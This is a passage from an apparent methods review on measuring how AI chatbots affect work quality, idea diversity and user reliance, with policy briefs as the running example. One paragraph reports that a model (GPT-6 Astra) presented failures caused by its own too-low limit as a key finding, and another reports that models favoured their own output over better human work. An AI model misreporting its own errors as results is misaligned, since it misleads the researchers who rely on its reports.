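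The way the team chose the pairs also raised the human figure a lot. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others from different views about what matters in research. A model that does worse than confident experts who have discussed the proposals might still do at least as well as a single expert working quickly.

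The models had the same rubric as the researchers, including the instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but they often focused on this anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same runs, it scored only about 23% on the 18 pairs that answered the same question, far worse than guessing. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. This mistake is especially relevant to policy briefs, because an LLM judge could similarly give high marks to a brief that covers every point in the assignment and miss that its recommendation is a bad idea. Running the judge with and without the assignment would help reveal this.

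The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The models did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model acting as a judge could make the same kind of mistake and reward a brief for a striking result that was an error.

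*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in a second round in November that none of six models met the standard for employees. Models also preferred their own output to better human work. In an experiment on policy briefs, a model judge makes much the same comparison when it weighs an unassisted officer's brief against one that a chatbot largely wrote.

### The case for using a judge anyway

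LLM judges may still be useful for easier comparisons. Two research proposals by the same model may differ in ways that only a specialist would notice, whereas one officer's brief may cite no evidence and another's plenty. The human-rated sample can show how well a judge does on a particular set of briefs.

The most obvious advantage of a model judge is that it saves people time. At half an hour per brief, two people would need 800 hours in total to rate 800 briefs. A model that read each brief five times would need 4,000 requests, which would cost $100 at 5,000 tokens (short chunks of text) per request and $5 per million tokens. Two people would still need 100 hours to rate 100 of the briefs for the correction. With only 80 briefs, a model would save so little time that people should probably rate them all.

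A language model's scores also don't vary with fatigue or time of day, as people's can. More usefully, researchers can experiment on the model. They can have it score a brief with and without headings in separate sessions, so that the first reading doesn't affect the second, whereas a person would remember the first version. This makes the model's biases easier to measure than a human panel's, even if they are larger.

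The same approach could help when experts want different things from a brief. Finance directors and housing managers could each rate the same 100 briefs, and the researcher could use each group's ratings to correct the judge's 800 scores. That would produce two estimates of the chatbot's effect, one by each group's standards, without asking either group to read the remaining 700 briefs.

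## Measuring originality and sameness across many people

Judges who score briefs one at a time can miss that fifty good ones are nearly the same. When fifty councils all try a six-month pilot in two departments, nobody learns whether another scheme would have worked better. If the chatbot underestimated the cost of covering the call centre, all fifty may repeat the mistake.

In the best-known study of this problem, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that plot ideas from generative AI made individual writers' stories more creative but less diverse as a group, according to *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025). In a meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel pooled six comparisons with 1,017 participants and estimated that working with AI reduced diversity by 0.86 standard deviations. This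 is a large effect, but it is based on very few comparisons and falls to 0.66 when one outlier is dropped.

### The distance between texts

Researchers usually measure sameness with text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning, and texts about similar things get similar lists. If each list is an arrow in space, the cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when their arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Then

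distance = 1 − cosine similarity

mean pairwise distance = sum of the distances between all pairs / number of pairs

Here are the distances for three briefs written without AI and three written with it:

| Pair of briefs | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Suppose raters gave the briefs 5, 6 and 6 out of 10 without AI, and 7, 7 and 8 with it. Every brief got a higher mark, even though the briefs became less varied as a group.

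Fifty briefs make 1,225 pairs, but a researcher can't treat the pairs as independent observations. Each brief belongs to 49 pairs, so one officer's unusual brief can shift 49 distances. A safer test randomly reassigns the officers to the two groups thousands of times and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one.

### Counting distinct ideas

A council can count its options by sorting ideas into categories, but not from a distance score such as 0.4. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) sorted ideas for fitness products by area of fitness, psychological need and product type. For example, a cardio coaching subscription and smart strength-training equipment might both meet the need to see progress. Together, they would cover five categories (two areas, one need and two product types) and two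 combinations.

Deng and colleagues collected ten ideas from each of 99 people and from each of 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and the model's covered 89. This compares people with a model working alone, so it doesn't show what people would produce with the model's help. A researcher could sort the policy briefs by recommendation, main argument and main source of evidence. Both groups would need the same number of briefs, because larger collections tend to contain more combinations.

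A plain count also treats an idea that appears once like one that appears forty times. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, use a measure that accounts for this:

effective number of ideas = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each idea's share of the total. If fifty briefs split evenly between adoption, a pilot and refusal, the effective number is 3. If 40 recommend a pilot and five recommend each of the others, it is 1.9.

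### Uses for a brick

Much of the evidence on AI and creativity comes from the alternate uses task, in which people have a few minutes to list unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick. *Explorations in human vs. generative AI creative performances* (Bangerl, Stefan and Pammer-Schindler, 2024) used this task to compare people with AI. The task usually produces up to four scores: fluency (the number of uses), flexibility (the number of kinds of use), elaboration (the amount of detail) and originality.

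Researchers can measure originality by asking raters to score each use, measuring the embedding distance between the object and the use, or giving a point for any use that fewer than, say, 5% of participants thought of. With the last method, the score depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose a chatbot suggests grinding a brick into pigment to 40 of its 50 users. Their answer would look original in a comparison with people who worked without AI, but not in a comparison among the 50 users.

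Adding up the scores also rewards people for listing more uses. Twelve uses worth 2 points each total 24, while ten uses worth 2.3 each total only 23, even though the second list is more original on average. Averaging the scores fixes this, but a long description can still seem more original than a short one.

*Creative or Uncreative Partner* (Lai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the length of ideas can matter. The researchers randomly assigned people to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 people) on the alternate uses task and a short story. Partners took turns. In McAuliffe's *Q&A* (2026), Roger Beaty, one of the researchers, says that the human pairs listed about 10 uses per object and the pairs with an AI listed about 12. The AI's ideas averaged about 13 words, compared with three for people's ideas. Working with AI seemed to make ideas more original, but this advantage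 disappeared once the team accounted for length.

The ideas of people working with AI were also more alike when the team pooled everyone's ideas. That alone is unsurprising, since the human pairs drew on 136 people and the other group on 72 people and one model. More tellingly, Beaty adds that people working with another person had more varied ideas themselves, even without counting their partner's. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* reports a similar advantage in originality for human pairs in an experiment with 202 students in Germany. Lai and colleagues compared working with AI to working with a human partner, so their study doesn't show whether people would have done better alone.

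### An AI that rewrites and an AI that asks

The effect on variety can depend on what the AI does. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes an experiment in which 486 people proposed new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. One group had no AI, and another could chat freely with GPT-4.1. In the "model-led" group, each person wrote an idea of up to ten words, and the model rewrote and expanded it. In the two "human-led" groups, people developed their own ideas while the model offered suggestions in one group and analogies and questions in the other. Everyone could edit the final idea.

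Four experts from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated each idea's originality and usefulness, and participants rated how much the idea felt like their own on a seven-point scale. To measure diversity, Maier and colleagues calculated the distance between each idea's embedding and the average embedding of the other ideas in its group.

| Condition | Quality | Diversity | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
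| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| AI rewrites | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 |
| AI suggests | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 |

The rewriting group produced the best ideas but the least varied ones. The planned tests compared its diversity with that of the question group, and the difference was 0.76 standard deviations. They did not compare it with that of people working without AI, whose diversity score was 0.343, against 0.309 for the rewriting group. Based on the published averages and spreads, that drop is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is probably real. This calculation is approximate because each person's diversity score depends on everyone else's ideas.

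Free chat produced as much variety as the questions did but did not improve quality. Maier and colleagues suggest that some participants ignored the constraints of the task. Ignoring the constraints can raise a diversity score. For example, a set of fifty briefs on the four-day week would score as more diverse if one officer submitted a brief on an unrelated topic.

Maier and colleagues report that the questions made people's ideas more diverse than their first attempts. This result is weaker than it looks because both versions were measured against the average of the first attempts, so the score would also have risen if everyone had moved to the same new idea. The diversity among the final ideas is better evidence.

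In a second experiment, 640 people invented a product for university students costing under £40, and 320 students rated the results. Rewriting and questions both improved quality again, and questions again led to more varied ideas than a single rewrite. Suggestions also led to more varied ideas than a single rewrite, by 1.04 standard deviations, although they had shown no significant advantage for car features. When the model improved each idea over several steps, the ideas were about as varied as with questions. The risk of similar ideas therefore seems to come mainly from having a model rewrite everyone's idea in one step, and less from using AI at all.

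### Essays that stopped taking sides

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, looked for sameness in people's conclusions. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to work without AI and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. In the second group, 27 people used the model heavily and 28 had it write little or none of their text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI.

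This increase is relative, such as a rise from 30% to 51%, so it doesn't mean that nearly 70% of the essays were neutral. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the essays as neutral or not. A bigger problem is that people chose how heavily to use the AI. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness might be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. Recording everyone's opinion beforehand would also show whether the chatbot's users had moved away from their original opinions.

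Heavy AI users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they reported about the same satisfaction with their essays as people who wrote without AI. A survey of satisfaction alone would not have revealed the difference.

Abdulhai and colleagues' other experiment avoids self-selection. They took 86 essays that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, about self-driving cars, along with experts' feedback and the students' own revisions. Three AI models then revised the same drafts using the same feedback. The students' revisions moved their essays' embeddings slightly, in various directions. The models' revisions moved them much further and in a common direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. One grammar edit reversed a student's claim that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks.

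No one was there to reject the models' changes. A careful student might have rejected some and kept more of the original meaning. The models also replaced much of the vocabulary and cut pronouns by 40–60% in general revisions, so some of the shift in the embeddings could come from a more formal style. In the examples, the models sometimes changed the argument too, but the embeddings don't measure how often this happened.

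### What an embedding measures

The same difficulty affects most of these results, because embeddings mix topic, style and meaning. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people both suggested eating more fruit but worded it differently, and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. An AI's descriptions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71. The difference in diversity between people and the model was two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as when measured with categories.

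Texts can look alike just because they share a topic. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues treated similarities above 0.8 as a sign that models were converging, and used answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that unrelated answers have a typical similarity of about 0.11, whereas different ideas answering the same prompt reach 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of those pairs exceed 0.8. With these same-prompt pairs as the baseline, some convergence remained, but less than the original comparison implied.

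Embeddings can also suggest an increase in variety when the number of ideas has hardly changed. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of diversity nearly tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

A researcher who cares about ideas should therefore have people list each brief's recommendation and main arguments in a standard form, without knowing who used AI, and measure how much the lists vary. Having a chatbot write the lists would be quicker, but it could add the sameness the study is meant to detect. If the briefs become more alike but the lists stay as varied as before, the chatbot has mainly affected the style. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) draws a similar distinction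 and concludes that AI polishing makes the expression of ideas more alike.

People also repeat each other without AI, so researchers need to measure how much. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, 80.5% of 750 AI metaphors for time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The team tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most were AI-generated. Deng and colleagues dealt with this problem by excluding anyone who spent more than 10% of the session on other screens, which removed 22 of 121 participants.

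### From bricks to policy briefs

Listing uses for a brick leaves out much of what makes professional work difficult. A use takes seconds to write, needs no evidence, and does no harm if it is impractical. The officer's recommendation has to fit a budget and the law, and someone may have to carry it out. Since the effect of AI suggestions differed between car features and student products, a result from either may not hold for briefs.

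Briefs can also be alike in ways that a list of ideas doesn't capture. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) says that most studies measure variety in words or ideas and ignore the structure of an argument. Fifty officers might recommend different schemes but all give three benefits, three risks and a call for further consultation. One chatbot also doesn't represent a whole profession's use of AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover only a few combinations of AI systems, tasks and users.

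### Harmful sameness and better answers

Less variety is sometimes an improvement. For example, ten officers without a chatbot might each give a different wrong length for the South Cambridgeshire trial, while all fifty officers with one correctly write 27 months. The researcher should therefore leave questions with a right answer out of the diversity score and check them separately.

For matters of judgement, the researcher can look at which ideas disappeared. Experts could rate a mixed set of recommendations, some found only in the briefs written without a chatbot and others only in the briefs written with one. If the missing recommendations are mostly bad, the officers have probably converged on better answers, but if many are as good as the ones that remain, the group has lost useful ideas.

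Another test is whether the briefs still respond to different circumstances. The researcher could assign officers to several invented councils, some struggling to recruit and others with long waits for repairs, and remove names and local figures before measuring the distances. The results might look like this:

| | Mean distance, same council | Mean distance, different councils |
|---|---|---|
| Without a chatbot | 0.5 | 0.7 |
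| With chatbot X | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| With chatbot Y | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Officers using chatbot X agree more about what each council needs, but they still give different councils different advice. Officers using chatbot Y write much the same brief for every council. A single diversity score calculated separately for each council would make the two chatbots look equally harmful. Expert ratings are still necessary, because officers using chatbot X could agree on bad advice for each council.

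How much a loss of variety matters also depends on how people will use the work. Suppose three ideas score 3, 5 and 9 without AI, and 6, 6 and 7 with it. The average rises from 5.7 to 6.3, but the top score falls from 9 to 7. A company that will develop only one idea would prefer the first set, whereas three councils that must each use their own officer's idea would do better on average with the second.

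## Reading prompts, edits and conversation logs

When officers write fifty similar briefs, they may have pasted in the chatbot's recommendation, or each may have weighed it against alternatives and agreed with it. Researchers can't tell which from the briefs alone. To find out, they can study the interaction trace, the record of prompts, replies, edits and timings from a working session.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, collected unusually complete traces. They asked 200 people to write a short story and another 400 to write a product pitch, and gave half of each group an AI assistant. The software saved the editor's text every five seconds and the whole conversation with the AI. Participants had to work in full-screen mode and couldn't switch tabs or paste from elsewhere, because the traces would have missed anything done in another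 window.

To get a score from a trace, a researcher chooses a unit, such as one prompt or one whole conversation, then labels or measures each unit and combines the results. The choice of unit alone can greatly change the score.

### Exploration, exploitation and "detrimental" engagement

Holstein, Diener and Spitzer (2025), in *From Consumption to Collaboration*, propose a scoring method designed for open-ended tasks. It has three steps:

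1. Divide the dialogue into segments. A new segment begins whenever the user switches between exploration (looking for new possibilities) and exploitation (developing an option already found).
2. Label each segment as constructive or detrimental engagement. Signs of constructive engagement are follow-up questions that build on earlier replies, references to the user's own situation, and criticism of the AI's suggestions. Detrimental engagement means taking in the replies passively.
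3. Divide the number of exploration segments by the total number of segments, and do the same for constructive segments.

If the policy officer asks what other councils have tried, that is exploration. Asking how a pilot would cover the call centre is exploitation.

Holstein and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented dialogue of seven prompts about building a market analysis tool. The user first asks what problems small businesses have with market data, then how to design a "freemium" price plan, with a free basic version. The next two prompts leave the thinking to the AI, and one of them begins "Just tell me". The user finishes by exploring ways to attract customers. Four of the seven prompts are exploratory (57.14%) and five are constructive (71.43%).

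These percentages don't follow the method, which counts segments. The dialogue switches from exploration to exploitation and back, so it has three segments, and the middle one is constructive at first and detrimental later. Depending on what the researcher counts, the same dialogue gets different scores:

| What is counted | Exploration | Constructive engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, as in the example | 4/7 = 57% | 5/7 = 71% |
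| Segments, as defined | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 or 3/3 = 67% or 100% |
| Segments, if a change in engagement also starts a new one | 2/4 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% |

Counting prompts is a better way to measure exploration than counting segments. Under the published definition, exploration and exploitation segments must alternate, so any long dialogue that keeps switching between them will score close to 50% on exploration. An officer who sends 19 exploratory prompts and then one about details has two segments and also scores 50%, whereas counting prompts would give 95%.

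Holstein and colleagues call the example's balance healthy, but nobody has established what a healthy balance is. GPT-4o labelled the prompts, and a model can make systematic errors in labelling just as it can in grading. Holstein and colleagues say researchers still have to test whether the method is reliable and valid, and whether its patterns are related to output quality.

### Labels that people have checked

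Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Task*, did much of this testing for a different set of labels. They studied university students who used AI assistants on a learning platform while writing practice questions, reviewing other students' work and answering questions. Each conversation got one label:

- Passive: the student makes a generic request, such as asking for feedback.
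- Active: the student asks about something specific but gives no reasoning.
- Constructive: the student offers an explanation, comparison or criticism.
- Interactive: the student and the AI develop an idea over several turns.

(A fifth label covered conversations that were off-task.)

Two researchers and GPT-5.5 separately labelled the same 200 conversations, and the team revised the instructions until agreement was high enough. In the final round, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.83 to 0.96 across labels between the two researchers, and from 0.62 to 0.85 between GPT-5.5 and either researcher. A later check is more convincing because it used 200 other conversations, which the team had not used to tune the instructions. One researcher labelled these without seeing GPT-5.5's answers, and kappa between the two was 0.65 to 0.83.

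Students whose conversations were labelled constructive or interactive also wrote multiple-choice questions that other students rated more highly, even after adjusting for the question writers' earlier ratings. The number of times students went back from the chat to their work didn't explain the difference. Students chose how to use the assistant, though, so those who already understood the topic may have both reasoned more in the chat and written better questions.

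The share of passive conversations also depended heavily on the task. It was 59% when students were reviewing other people's work and 26% when they were writing their own questions. Comparing one officer's score for writing a brief with another's for reviewing one would therefore be a mistake.

### How much came from the AI

Other measures track how much of the AI's output ended up in the finished work. The simplest is the share of characters that the AI supplied, which *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) uses for essays.

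Jo and Raghavan instead count runs of ten words for stories and three words for the much shorter pitches. A run counts as the AI's if it appears in one of the AI's replies but not in the user's prompt for that reply. Suppose the officer asks, "Should we try a six-month pilot?" and the chatbot replies, "A six-month pilot would limit disruption." The officer then writes, "A six-month pilot would limit the risk." Three of that sentence's five three-word runs also appear in the reply, but "a six-month pilot" came from the officer's prompt. Two of the five runs therefore count as the AI's, for a score of 40%.

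This method credits people for their own phrases but misses paraphrases. Jo and Raghavan therefore also tried a version based on embeddings, and its scores correlated strongly with the original ones (at least 0.89). That is reassuring for these tasks, although the two scores could still differ widely for individual writers.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring edit distance and semantic similarity. They would normalise the edit distance, for example by dividing it by the length of the longer text. If the chatbot writes "The council should adopt a four-day week" and the officer changes "adopt" to "reject", the distance is only one word in seven, or 0.14, even though the edit reverses the sentence's meaning.

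Semantic similarity doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because texts that support and oppose the same plan can have similar embeddings (Li, Zhu and Narechania, 2026, *Alignment-Process-Outcome*). Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring similarity for both sentences and paragraphs, which can show whether someone borrowed a few lines or the content of a whole passage. A researcher still has to check which side the writer takes.

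*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) scores how similar each finished essay is to the AI's replies from the same session, and treats a higher score as a sign that the writer used more of the AI's phrasing. Like the diversity scores discussed earlier, this score needs a baseline.

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) measured how similar people's writing is to an AI suggestion they haven't seen. Their 47 participants each completed two writing tasks about a short story by O. Henry, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The researchers compared every response with the suggestion for that task, whether or not the writer had seen it. Similarity of meaning averaged 0.676 for people who saw the suggestion and 0.642 for people who didn't. Without the second figure, the first would look like strong evidence of copying.

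People who saw the suggestion matched it more closely in wording, structure and sentiment, but the difference in meaning was not statistically significant. Yet of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned wording or paraphrasing. They may have underestimated how much wording they had picked up, or the embeddings may have been too crude to detect when someone had borrowed a direction.

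A person can copy a lot of a chatbot's text while adopting few of its ideas, or the reverse. Suppose officer A decides on a pilot and works out three arguments for it before opening the chatbot, then pastes in the chatbot's background section on employment law. Officer B asks the chatbot what to recommend and why, then rewrites the whole answer.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the chatbot | 400 of 800 (50%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
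| Recommendation and main arguments that came from the chatbot | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Officer A relied on the chatbot more for text, and officer B more for the decision. A council would usually care more about reliance on the chatbot for the decision. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a similar influence on people who wrote with an AI that suggested text as they typed. They shifted from finding ideas in their own memory to judging and elaborating on the AI's ideas.

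To detect this kind of influence, a researcher can trace each idea to the turn where it first appeared. Ibrahim and colleagues propose following reliance from turn to turn, partly to see whether early suggestions anchor later decisions. If the chatbot mentions a pilot in its second reply and the officer never considers anything else, that reply may have determined the officer's choice. But the officer might have thought of a pilot anyway, so the researcher also needs to know what officers recommend without a chatbot.

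Jo and Raghavan's snapshots show changes that may not appear in a final score. Stories written with AI started out very alike and became more varied as people edited them. Some participants could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality, and the two groups' stories began to diverge only after about 12 minutes. The incentive therefore seems to have affected people's edits more than their initial prompts.

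None of these measures shows that someone relied on AI too much. Welzel and Vincent use "adoption" for what they measured and reserve "overreliance" for adoption shown to cause harm. Other researchers would benefit from making the same distinction.

### Which prompt follows which

Totals and averages ignore order. An officer who asks for a draft and then questions it may send the same kinds of prompts as one who asks the questions first. Transition network analysis keeps some of this information by calculating how often one kind of prompt follows another:

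probability that B follows A = times B comes straight after A / times anything comes straight after A

If an officer objects to a reply ten times and follows six of those objections with a more detailed specification, the probability is 0.6. The researcher draws each kind of prompt as a circle and each probability as an arrow between circles.

Saqr, Misiejuk and López-Pernas (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI*, applied this method to 122 conversations by 49 students on a network science course. The students had to get a language model to generate datasets with certain properties, such as a network in which one country has more connections than any other. The researchers labelled each part of a prompt as an instruction, context, a specification, agreement, disagreement or a polite request.

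About 84% of conversations began with an instruction. After disagreeing, students added a specification 52.5% of the time and gave another instruction 33.9% of the time. Saqr and colleagues summarise the pattern as "instruct, serve, repeat" and conclude that students gave orders more than they collaborated.

However, most of these transitions happened within a single prompt, because one prompt could get several labels in a row. For example, "List the trade links between 20 countries" gives an instruction, some context and a specification. The 122 conversations contained 289 prompts and 726 labels. That makes 604 transitions, of which at most 167 could have been between prompts. More than 70% of the network therefore describes the order of parts within a prompt, which is weak evidence about how students responded to the AI.

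The study also had no label for students asking the AI to explain something or offering their own analysis, so those forms of collaboration couldn't appear in the network. And the assignments told students to have the model generate something, which encourages them to give it instructions.

High and low achievers didn't differ significantly in any of the tests, and the kinds of prompts students used explained very little of the variation in their grades. The pattern may describe how students worked on these assignments, but there is no sign that it made their datasets worse.

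### Measuring new ideas during a session

Umarova, Wise and colleagues (2025), in *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation*, tried to measure when new ideas appear in a text. They had 29 students each write two articles, one with an AI that suggested the next sentence and one with an AI that asked probing questions. The software took snapshots as the students wrote. For each pair of consecutive snapshots, the researchers calculated

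semantic expansion = 1 − similarity / (change in number of sentences + 1)

where similarity is based on word embeddings. A high value is supposed to mean that the text gained new ideas.

The division is meant to adjust for the amount of text that changed, but it can give padding a higher score than a new argument. Suppose the officer replaces one sentence with a new argument, and the snapshots have a similarity of 0.90. The expansion is 1 − 0.90/1 = 0.10. If the officer instead adds three sentences that repeat earlier points, the similarity might be 0.99, and the expansion is 1 − 0.99/4 = 0.75. Deleting three sentences would have much the same effect. The measure needs to be tested on repetition and deletion before it is used.

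Besides using the formula, Umarova and colleagues interviewed the students and looked for new ideas in the articles by hand. The type of AI mattered less than how students used it. Sessions produced the most new ideas when the student and the AI built on each other's ideas, and the fewest when most ideas came from the AI. Two students defeated the purpose of the questioning AI by collecting its questions, sorting them by topic and editing them into prose.

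The researchers sorted the sessions into these groups afterwards, so the comparison doesn't show that working differently would have given the same student more ideas. Students with little to say about a topic may have left more to the AI.

### Learning what the log leaves out

A student in a study by Umarova and colleagues was writing about climate change when the AI suggested an awkward sentence about efficient road networks. The student didn't accept or reject it straight away. A log would record this as a pause, but in the interview the student described wondering what the sentence meant, then doing some research on city planning and taking the article in a new direction.

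The team learned this through a retrospective think-aloud. A researcher recorded the screen in silence, then replayed the session and asked the student to describe their thoughts at each moment. This method doesn't interrupt the work, but people may forget what they were thinking or invent a tidy reason for it. In a live think-aloud, as in the study of data scientists and designers described earlier, people talk as they work. They have less to remember, but talking can change how they work.

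Participatory prompting involves the researcher more directly. Sarkar, Drosos and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory prompting*, developed it to find out where AI could help people with their own work. Participants bring a real problem, and each turn has five steps:

1. The participant says what they want to ask.
2. The researcher rewrites the request using techniques prepared in advance and sends it to the AI.
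3. The participant reads the reply.
4. The researcher asks whether the reply is useful, surprising or misleading, and why.
5. The researcher helps the participant decide what to ask next.

For example, an officer might ask for councils that have tried a four-day week, and the researcher might add an instruction to search the web and cite sources. The officer's reaction could show that they distrust figures from councils much larger than their own, a concern they might never have typed into a chatbot.

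*It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), which applies the method to data analysis, says the method compensates for differences in how well people write prompts. Because the researcher writes the prompts, the method is useful for studying what people need from an AI but can't measure how well they work with one. Sarkar and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompting techniques are subjective and hard to reproduce. Another team might use different techniques and get different reactions.

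### From behaviour to thought

Tankelevitch and colleagues describe prompting as a window into cognition, including people's expertise and strategies. Prompts do sometimes show what a person has thought about. For example, an officer who asks whether the COVID adjustment hides a decline in repairs has clearly thought about the evidence. If an officer doesn't ask, that is much weaker evidence that they haven't thought about it, because people don't type most of what they think.

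Prompts don't always show how much thought a person has put in. Suppose an officer spends twenty minutes comparing three options on paper and then types, "Write up option 2." Holstein and colleagues' method would probably label this prompt detrimental. Another officer asks "What are the limitations?" after every reply and skims the answers. The method would probably label these prompts constructive, because they are follow-up questions and appear to challenge the AI. Zhuang and colleagues had the same problem with ready-made requests that students could send by clicking a button. They classified these as passive by rule, but a student who clicked for feedback may have thought hard about the reply.

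Copying is just as ambiguous. An officer who pastes in a standard paragraph on employment law may be saving time to work on the recommendation. Tankelevitch and colleagues ask when people who seem lazy are really putting their effort elsewhere. To answer that for the officer, a researcher would need to know how the officer used the time saved.

The word "detrimental" adds to the problem because it assumes harm. If a study reported that a new chatbot doubled detrimental engagement, readers would assume that it had harmed people, when the researchers had observed only more short, directive prompts. Researchers would do better to call them short, directive prompts, and then test whether they predict a separate result, such as false claims left in the brief or trouble answering the committee's questions. Zhuang and colleagues found that their labels were linked to the quality of students' work,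 while Saqr and colleagues found almost no link between theirs and grades. Each set of labels therefore needs its own test, preferably on the task where researchers will use it.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that process and outcome are structurally separate. They picture a collaboration as a path from the centre of a disc to its edge, where distance from the centre represents progress and direction determines which solution the team reaches. Distance and direction are independent in this picture, so they conclude that a winding path can lead to as good an outcome as a straight one. That conclusion follows from how they drew the disc and isn't evidence about real teams. Their warning against scores that penalise backtracking is still sensible, because such a score would mark down an officer who finds a fatal flaw and starts again.

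The best argument for process measures is that they can help explain why outcomes differ. In Jo and Raghavan's product-pitch study, people with AI wrote more varied pitches when their bonus depended on originality. The finished pitches alone couldn't show whether they had stopped using the AI. The traces showed that they had kept prompting it but copied less. A median of 67% of their word runs came from the AI, compared with 87% among people rewarded for technical quality. The *ChatBench* transcripts also helped trace wrong answers back to vague questions.

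Such explanations still need testing. Jo and Raghavan randomly assigned the bonuses but not the amount of copying, and they call that part of their analysis purely descriptive. A stronger test would change the behaviour itself. Umarova and colleagues tried this with one student, using a version of the sentence-suggesting AI that stopped for two minutes whenever the student seemed to be echoing it. The student produced a similar amount of new ideas in much less time. With eighty officers, a researcher could randomly require half to open each source before using a claim from it, then count the false claims in both groups' briefs.

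## Asking users about their own work

Logs don't record how a session felt to the officer or how much thought went into a short prompt, so researchers also ask officers directly. They treat some answers as evidence about something else, as when an officer says the chatbot saved an hour, and others as the outcome being measured, as when an officer says the brief doesn't feel like their own work.

Users' reports of how long a task took need an outside check, because timing the task can show that they are wrong. Reports of how much users feel the work is their own may not need such a check, since no instrument measures that feeling better than asking does.

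| Question for the officer | What could contradict the answer? |
|---|---|
| Did the chatbot save you time? | The time officers take with and without it |
| Is the brief accurate? | The brief's sources |
| Does the brief feel like your own work? | Nothing outside the officer |
| Are you satisfied with it? | Nothing outside the officer |
| Did you achieve what you wanted? | It depends on the goal |

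An officer's own judgment settles whether they met their goal only if the goal was a feeling, such as a less stressful afternoon. Whether they finished by five can be checked against the clock. An officer who wanted to understand the policy well enough to defend it may feel ready and still be unable to answer the committee's first question.

### Developers who felt faster

The best-known test of self-reported speed comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 software developers list a total of 246 real tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks actually took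 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had also worked on their projects for five years on average, which left less for an AI to add. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant today, because a better model doesn't make people better at estimating how much time it saves.

The 19% figure also came from self-reports, since the developers logged their own time on each task. They were fairly good at judging how long individual tasks would take. Becker and colleagues found that their forecasts correlated with the logged times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They went wrong when comparing a task they had done with a version of it they hadn't. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel quicker.

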